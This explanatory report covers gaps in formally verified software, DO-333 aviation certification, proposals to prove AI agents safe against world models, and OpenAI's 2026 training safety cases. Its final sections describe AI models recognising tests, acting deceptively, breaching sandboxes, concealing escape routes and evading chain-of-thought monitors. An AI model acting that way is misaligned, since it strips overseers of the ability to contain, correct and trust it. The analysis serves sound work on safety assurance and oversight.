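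Chapar was supposed to prevent clients from seeing an effect without its cause. Its algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by UDP, which may lose or duplicate messages. In one test, client A set a value to "NA" and then to "Request". Client B read "Request" and wrote "Reply" elsewhere. The network then delivered A's first update again, so client C saw B's reply but found "NA" where the request should have been.

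None of these assumptions is circular, because each can be tested without first deciding whether the theorem is true, for example by sending a server half a request or the same update twice. Either nobody had run such tests or nobody had acted on the results. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network has the properties their proof assumes. They were right about the theorem, but their users' servers communicated over UDP, which does not guarantee those properties.

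Even verified code can contain faults. One Verdi function, which the developers had generated from their proof, ran out of memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the list the function returned but not the memory needed to build it. Nine of the 11 interface faults made servers crash or hang. Verdi's and Chapar's developers had set out to prove only safety properties, and a server that stops responding does not violate those.

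One of the two specification faults was circular. A Chapar example was meant to check that anyone who sees the announcement of a new photo can also see the photo. The program tested whether the announcement read "Uploaded" and, if so, asserted that the announcement was not empty. That assertion is true even if the servers behave incorrectly. The correct version asserts that the photo is not empty.

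The other specification fault was an omission. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that a server could carry out the same request twice, and the program still verified. IronFleet's developers did not accept that this was a fault, because they had never understood their specification to exclude this. They added a comment to the source code to clarify the point.

The faults in IronFleet's tools could make any proof worthless. The package contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on starting. The program managing the verification read a line reporting no errors and stopped before the next line, which reported the crash. It therefore passed every program, including one that asserted "false". A third fault made the verifier report success if the user interrupted it. Adding `assert false`, the test for contradictory assumptions, would have exposed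 the first two faults. Fonseca and colleagues included similar checks in a testing toolkit, which detects 13 of the 16 faults.

Fonseca and colleagues found no faults in how the verified systems implemented their protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. In four widely used unverified systems, users and developers had reported 12 protocol faults in one year. Fonseca and colleagues caution against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are larger, do more and have far more users. Still, the faults they found in the verified systems were outside what the proofs covered, which suggests that the proofs had worked.

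Similar gaps still turn up. In 2026 Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* described faults in several programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses. Raft's formal specification covers only the core of the protocol, and programmers still have to turn it into code. Antithesis sells testing services, so it has an interest in such findings. The programs apparently had no proofs, so the faults are weak evidence of how reliable verified code has become since 2017. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, report that people still disagree about whether machine-checked proofs are practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects.

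### What DO-333 asks of a proof

Developers of aircraft software usually get it approved by following DO-178C. Under this standard, they write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level ones, write source code, and compile it into the object code that the processor runs. They check each result against the one before it by review, analysis or testing. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, sets out when a formal proof can replace some of these checks. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and two other members of the group that drafted DO-333, had explained the planned rules a year earlier.

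The method must be sound, which means that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. A program that tries ten requests and then reports that no dose ever exceeds 10 is not sound. A sound method may raise false alarms. *Relation to safety standards*, from AbsInt, a company that sells analysis tools, quotes the same soundness rule from the published supplement.

A sound proof system can still accept a circular proof, as Lean does with the axiom version of the pump proof. Another rule addresses this problem by requiring developers to describe and justify every assumption behind an analysis, including those about the target computer and the range of the input data. A developer who submitted `dose_le_ten` would therefore have to give independent evidence that no dose exceeds 10, which would make the proof unnecessary.

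Brown and colleagues also require developers to resolve any contradiction among their formal statements before further analysis, which guards against vacuous proofs.

Another rule requires the formal statement of a requirement to be a "conservative representation" of the informal one, so that software that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The slides *Changing the way the world thinks* describe this objective as unique among the DO-178 documents. If the hospital requires that no dose exceed 10 units, a proof that no dose exceeds 9 would be conservative, but a proof that no dose exceeds 12 would not. Developers have to establish the match by review or analysis, which can be much harder when the requirement takes a page of English to state.

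They must also show that what they proved about the source code is true of the object code, as the seL4 team does with its automatic tool. *Using Formal Proof to meet Executable Object Code and Coverage Objectives* (O'Halloran and Tudor, 2017) describes a first attempt to verify object code automatically for certification. Testing the object code is still mandatory, and Brown and colleagues expect it always will be.

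A proof covers every case of the requirement it addresses, but it cannot reveal that another requirement is missing. Developers therefore have to show that their requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output. If they cannot, they must go back to measuring how much of the code their tests exercise. Reviewers also look for code that never runs and decide whether each requirement the designers added themselves is justified.

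Developers also need evidence about the tool that carries out the method. IronFleet's verifier used a sound method, but a fault in the program around it made it accept anything. NASA later funded a project on this problem, and the project's *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report* covers soundness issues in three categories of tools and ways to reduce the risk when developers chain several tools together.

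### Following one assumption to its evidence

NASA expected that companies would need more guidance than DO-333 gives them, and in 2012 it commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to write some. The resulting 2014 report, NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, uses a flight guidance system with two channels as its example. The system compares what the aircraft is doing with what the pilots want and works out the correction. The report has one case study each for theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation. It concentrates on the evidence that each method produces and does not attempt a complete certification.

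Abstract interpretation runs a program on ranges of values instead of single values. If a and b each lie between −10 and 10, then a − b lies between −20 and 20. This kind of analysis can prove that no calculation will produce a number too large for the computer to store.

In an invented example, the guidance software subtracts the measured vertical speed from the one the pilot has selected, both in feet per minute. It stores the result in 16 bits, which can hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. A result above 32,767 would wrap round to a negative number, and the software could then command a descent when it should command a climb. Without assumptions about the inputs, the analyser has to allow for a difference of 65,535, so it gives a warning. An engineer adds the assumption that both speeds lie between −10,000 and 10,000. The difference then lies between −20,000 and 20,000, and the analyser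 proves that no overflow can occur.

The assumption is not circular, because a measured speed of 12,000 would violate it without causing an overflow if the selected speed were 0. A certification reviewer would next ask where the figure of 10,000 came from. If the engineer chose it because it made the warning go away, nothing supports it yet.

The reviewer can check the range of the selected speed in the specification for the pilots' control panel, which limits the setting to 6,000 in either direction. A tester who turns the knob as far as it will go confirms this. The reviewer needs the sensor's interface document for the range of the measured speed, which is 20,000 in either direction. The engineer's assumption was therefore false, but the proof still works with the correct figures because their sum is only 26,000.

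The document describes a working sensor. When a technician disconnects the sensor on a test bench, the input reads 32,767. If the pilot has selected a descent of 6,000, the difference is −38,767, which the computer stores as 26,769, turning a command to descend into a command to climb.

The developers can fix this by limiting the measured speed to between -20,000 and 20,000 before the subtraction. The analyser can then derive the range from the source code without an assumption about the sensor. The reviewer still needs evidence that the compiled program contains the limit and that the aircraft's computer applies it. That evidence includes a comparison of the source code with the object code and a test on the actual computer that feeds in 32,767 and records the resulting command.

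In that test the software stores −26,000, so the overflow no longer occurs. But the aircraft is now responding to an unconnected sensor. To prevent this, someone has to add a requirement that the software recognize a failed sensor and stop using its readings. The proof about overflow would succeed with or without that requirement.

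## Proposals to prove AI systems safe relative to a model of the world

The overflow proof for the flight guidance software needed only a few facts from outside the program, such as the range of a sensor, and a reviewer could look them up. An AI agent that runs a warehouse or advises patients can affect the world in many more ways, so a proof that it does no harm needs a description of every effect that matters.

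Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed writing such descriptions and proving AI systems safe relative to them. Their approach has three components. The world model W describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. The safety specification S defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier then proves that the system, acting in a world that behaves as W describes, satisfies S. If A is a description of the agent, the verifier establishes

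W, A ⊢ S

or "if the world is as W describes and the agent is as A describes, then S holds".

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence that an AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its precautions within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. A proof, by contrast, covers every input that the world model W allows. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a certainty. Nobody has to understand how the AI system works internally, because the verifier can check the system's output.

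The definition also requires W to model every future effect of the system that is relevant to S and, where feasible, to allow too many possibilities rather than too few. The proof cannot establish that W meets these requirements, because it assumes W.

### An AI agent in charge of a chemical store

Suppose an AI agent controls the inlet of a tank in a chemical store. If the pressure in the tank reaches 10 bar, a disc bursts and toxic gas escapes. S is the requirement that no toxic release occurs. Call an action dangerous if it would cause a release unless somebody stopped it. A first world model, W₁, has two premises:

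- A release occurs only if a dangerous action by the agent goes ahead.
- The operator stops every dangerous action.

The proof is short. A release can occur only if a dangerous action goes ahead, and the operator stops every dangerous action, so no release occurs.

The proof never uses A. We can replace the agent with one that always opens the inlet fully, and the verifier will still report success. This mutation test shows that the proof is no evidence that the agent behaves well. The second premise also begs the question by Rushby's strict test, because if no release occurs, then no dangerous action went ahead, so the operator stopped any that the agent attempted.

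A manager could look for independent support by running drills. If the operator stops 300 simulated dangerous actions in a row, the calculation used for the Therac-25 rules out only miss rates above about 1%. Suppose the operator has a 1% chance of missing each dangerous action, independently of the others. The chance of a year without a release is then 0.99², or about 98%, if the agent attempts two dangerous actions a year, but below 1% if it attempts 500. The agent's behaviour was irrelevant only because W₁ assumed a perfect operator.

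A second world model, W₂, replaces the operator with an automatic shut-off valve. The tank starts below 7 bar, and the peak pressure depends on four measured premises:

- With the inlet fully open, the pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar per second.
- The sensor's reading is within 0.3 bar of the true pressure.
- The valve closes completely within 5 seconds of a reading of 7 bar, and stays closed.
- The pressure does not rise while the valve is closed.

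Until the reading reaches 7 bar, the true pressure is at most 7.3. It can then rise for at most 5 more seconds, so the peak is at most

7 + 0.3 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.3 bar

The proof would work for any valve closing time below 13.5 seconds. If the valve takes 14 seconds to close, the bound is 10.1 bar and the proof fails.

The harmful agent passes this check too, which is an advantage here because the theorem is about the store: no sequence of commands to the inlet can burst the disc. Unlike in W₁, a technician can time the valve with a stopwatch without first deciding whether the store is safe. The conclusion also doesn't imply the premise about the valve, since a tank with a slow valve would have no releases either if nobody ever opened the inlet.

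To learn about the agent's own decisions, we need a check that rejects bad ones. Suppose the store has no automatic valve, and a verifier examines each of the agent's plans before anyone carries it out. The reading is 6 bar and the inlet takes up to 5 seconds to close. The verifier accepts a plan to open the inlet for 12 seconds, because the pressure would peak at 6.3 + 0.2 × 17 = 9.7 bar at most, but rejects a plan to open it for 15 seconds, because the pressure could reach 10.3 bar.

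W₂ also needs two premises that are easy to forget, and they are the last two in this table.

| Premise of W₂ | Independent support | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar per second | a trial with a harmless gas | a more powerful pump |
| Sensor error is at most 0.3 bar | comparison with a second gauge | drift with age |
| Valve closes within 5 seconds and stays closed | repeated timing | corrosion |
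| Pressure does not rise once the valve is closed | a trial, and analysis of the tank's contents | a chemical reaction that heats the tank |
| The agent can affect the tank only through the inlet | inspection of the wiring, and attempts to break in | a password that lets the agent raise the 7-bar threshold |
| No gas escapes below 10 bar | a leak test | a cracked seal |

The fifth premise differs from the others because the agent, unlike a pump or a seal, might work to make it false by looking for gaps in the model.

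### Does the difficulty only move into the model?

A common objection to guaranteed safe AI is that it only moves the hard part of the problem, because nobody can prove that the world model W matches the world or that the safety specification S captures what people want.

For the tank, S became a limit on pressure. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. The pressure limit belongs at about level 3, which covers narrow properties that are fairly easy to state formally. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "never give harmful advice" is far harder, because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world. Even perfect physics would not be enough to tell us whether a molecule is toxic to people, because we would also need facts about human cells that have to come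 from observation.

Attackers also look for whatever a model leaves out. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of a memory chip so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory changes only when a program writes to it would remain valid, but it would not protect the machine.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is useful, as seL4's published list of assumptions shows, but stating the premise about the operator explicitly in W₁ does not make it better supported.

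They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because the system would need something like one itself. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while W has to be right about every plan the verifier might approve. The attacker's model also doesn't have to be human-readable.

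**Conservative models.** Their more practical replies concern how to build W. A model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate may be impossible, so they propose specifying a set of things each person might do and requiring S to hold for all of them. For example, the operator might press the stop button, ignore the alarm or press the wrong button. With W₁ the proof then fails, because S does not hold if the operator does nothing. With W₂ it still succeeds, unless the operator has a key that overrides the valve. In that case, the store's owner has to remove the key or find evidence about how operators use it.

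The drawback of this kind of caution is that the more W allows, the less anyone can prove. The top level of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models uses no model at all and requires S to hold in every possible world. "No toxic release" doesn't meet that standard, because in some possible world a lorry drives into the tank.

**Probabilistic bounds.** W can also be wrong some of the time. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a policy proved safe relative to W is safe in reality with probability at least

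(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the tank's controller takes one step per second and ε is one in a million. The bound is about 0.92 for a day, but practically zero for a year. A bound of 0.99 for a year requires an ε of at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly one error per century. By the rule used for the Therac-25, supporting that figure would take about 300 years of observation without an error, or one year with 300 identical tanks. Engineers would therefore have to base the figure mostly on evidence about the parts.

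The observations would also have to resemble the conditions in which the agent will work. Dalrymple and colleagues warn against relying on tests because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. The same warning applies to ε, because an agent that searches for unusual plans may find the cases where W is wrong much more often than chance would.

**Human audit.** At level 3 of the scale for world models, experts fully audit W, which may come partly from machine learning. An auditor would spot the operator premise in W₁ immediately. The same premise would be harder to find in a 100,000-line model written by an AI system. Provers trained to satisfy a proof checker have already produced proofs with gaps that the checker missed.

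Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, accepts that as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Among other remedies, she proposes tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. But she lists how much AI can help as an open question, since that depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are. If one AI system writes W, audits W and is then certified by a proof from W, the audit is useful only if the system is already trustworthy. The test with a harmful agent avoids this circularity, because anyone can run it without trusting the system that wrote the model.

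Ammann also proposes checking, while the system runs, whether observations still fit the model. In the chemical store, a monitor might record that the valve took 9 seconds to close. That contradicts W₂, but the pressure could have reached at most 9.1 bar, so the staff would learn that the model was wrong before anyone was hurt. Monitoring works for errors that develop gradually, but it would give little warning of a password that lets the agent raise the threshold.

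### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

The remaining reply is to choose domains where W is easier to support, and the largest programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, has moved that way. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published the programme's plan in early 2024. ARIA aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

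Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out a revised plan in May 2026. AI had progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the machine learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA (2025) had said it chose this field partly because it needed results sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology than in other fields.

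Cybersecurity is also a sensible choice for limiting circularity, because much of W then describes processors, compilers and network protocols, which people can inspect and attack. Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers. The attacks were on real systems, including a manned helicopter, so they tested the assumptions as well as the code.

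The change also leaves the original question largely unanswered. A proof that a cryptographic library is correct makes the library harder for an AI agent to attack, but it does not prove that the agent is safe. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy grids, medical devices and scientific models, both before the programme ends in late 2027 and afterwards. She expects that for some scientific models the goal may have to shift from correctness to consistency. Consistency is a much weaker goal, which W₁ already meets.

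### OpenAI's safety cases for training

AI companies have meanwhile begun to write safety cases without formal proofs. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI systems "nascent". In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wants developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

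According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's training guidelines rest on alignment, containment and monitoring, and do not cover deployment. This means a training run is acceptably safe if the model doesn't try to do harm, if it can't reach anything it could harm, or if somebody stops it in time.

A safety case that assumed the model was aligned would be close to assuming its conclusion. OpenAI avoids this in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), where it writes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm and should not rely on sandboxing alone. A safety case that uses both as premises therefore needs separate evidence for each.

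The evidence for alignment comes mostly from tests, which a model may recognise as tests. The guidelines recommend measuring how often this happens and setting thresholds that block further progress. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees' use of a model built for long tasks also revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed. But tests can produce unwelcome results. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. AECL had dismissed unwelcome evidence about the Therac-25.

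The incident record is less useful as support. OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour in September but warned that they did not show how often such behaviour occurs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

**Containment** can be a better-supported assumption, because people can test a sandbox by attacking it, whatever they believe about the model inside. So far, the evidence is against assuming that containment holds. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past internal controls and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access through a flaw in the handling of internet addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

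OpenAI now has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. This is a demanding test only if the models really try. A model could keep an escape route by not reporting it, so the evidence for containment would still depend on the model's alignment. One could check for this by planting known holes in the sandbox and counting how many the models report, though a model might report only the easy ones.

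**Monitoring** takes the place of the operator in W₁. The guidelines recommend a live system that alerts a person on call, but they do not assume the person always responds. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. IT之家's November report adds that OpenAI can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop order, without relying on each project's own shutdown mechanism.

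This delay is bounded, like the valve's, and engineers can measure it. But bounding the pressure also required knowing the sensor's error and how fast pressure rises. The equivalents here are how often the monitor misses a harmful action, how long it takes to notice one, and how much damage an agent can do per second. The rate of damage is especially hard to bound for an agent with internet access, so the 35-second bound is of little use unless the agent stays contained.

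The monitor also depends on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. The guidelines would keep this text from the automated graders that score the model in training, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions. This removes one reason the text might be misleading, but doesn't establish that the text is complete.

Somebody also has to judge whether the list of risks is complete. The guidelines call for recorded dissents and a review of residual risks, and the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto a run. thezvi welcomes the guidelines but worries that they rely on enumerating risks, and doubts that following all of them would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The vetoes would matter more than the paperwork, given what happened to the Nimrod's "Open" hazards, but all three people who hold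 them work for the company that wants the run to go ahead.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026, though with less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

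The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model could subvert its developers without detectable reasoning, finding no attempts would be weak evidence that there were none. The fourth claim therefore needs its own evidence. Assessors could get some by training a model to subvert its instructions and counting how often the monitors catch it. This test doesn't require them to assume that OpenAI's other models behave well.
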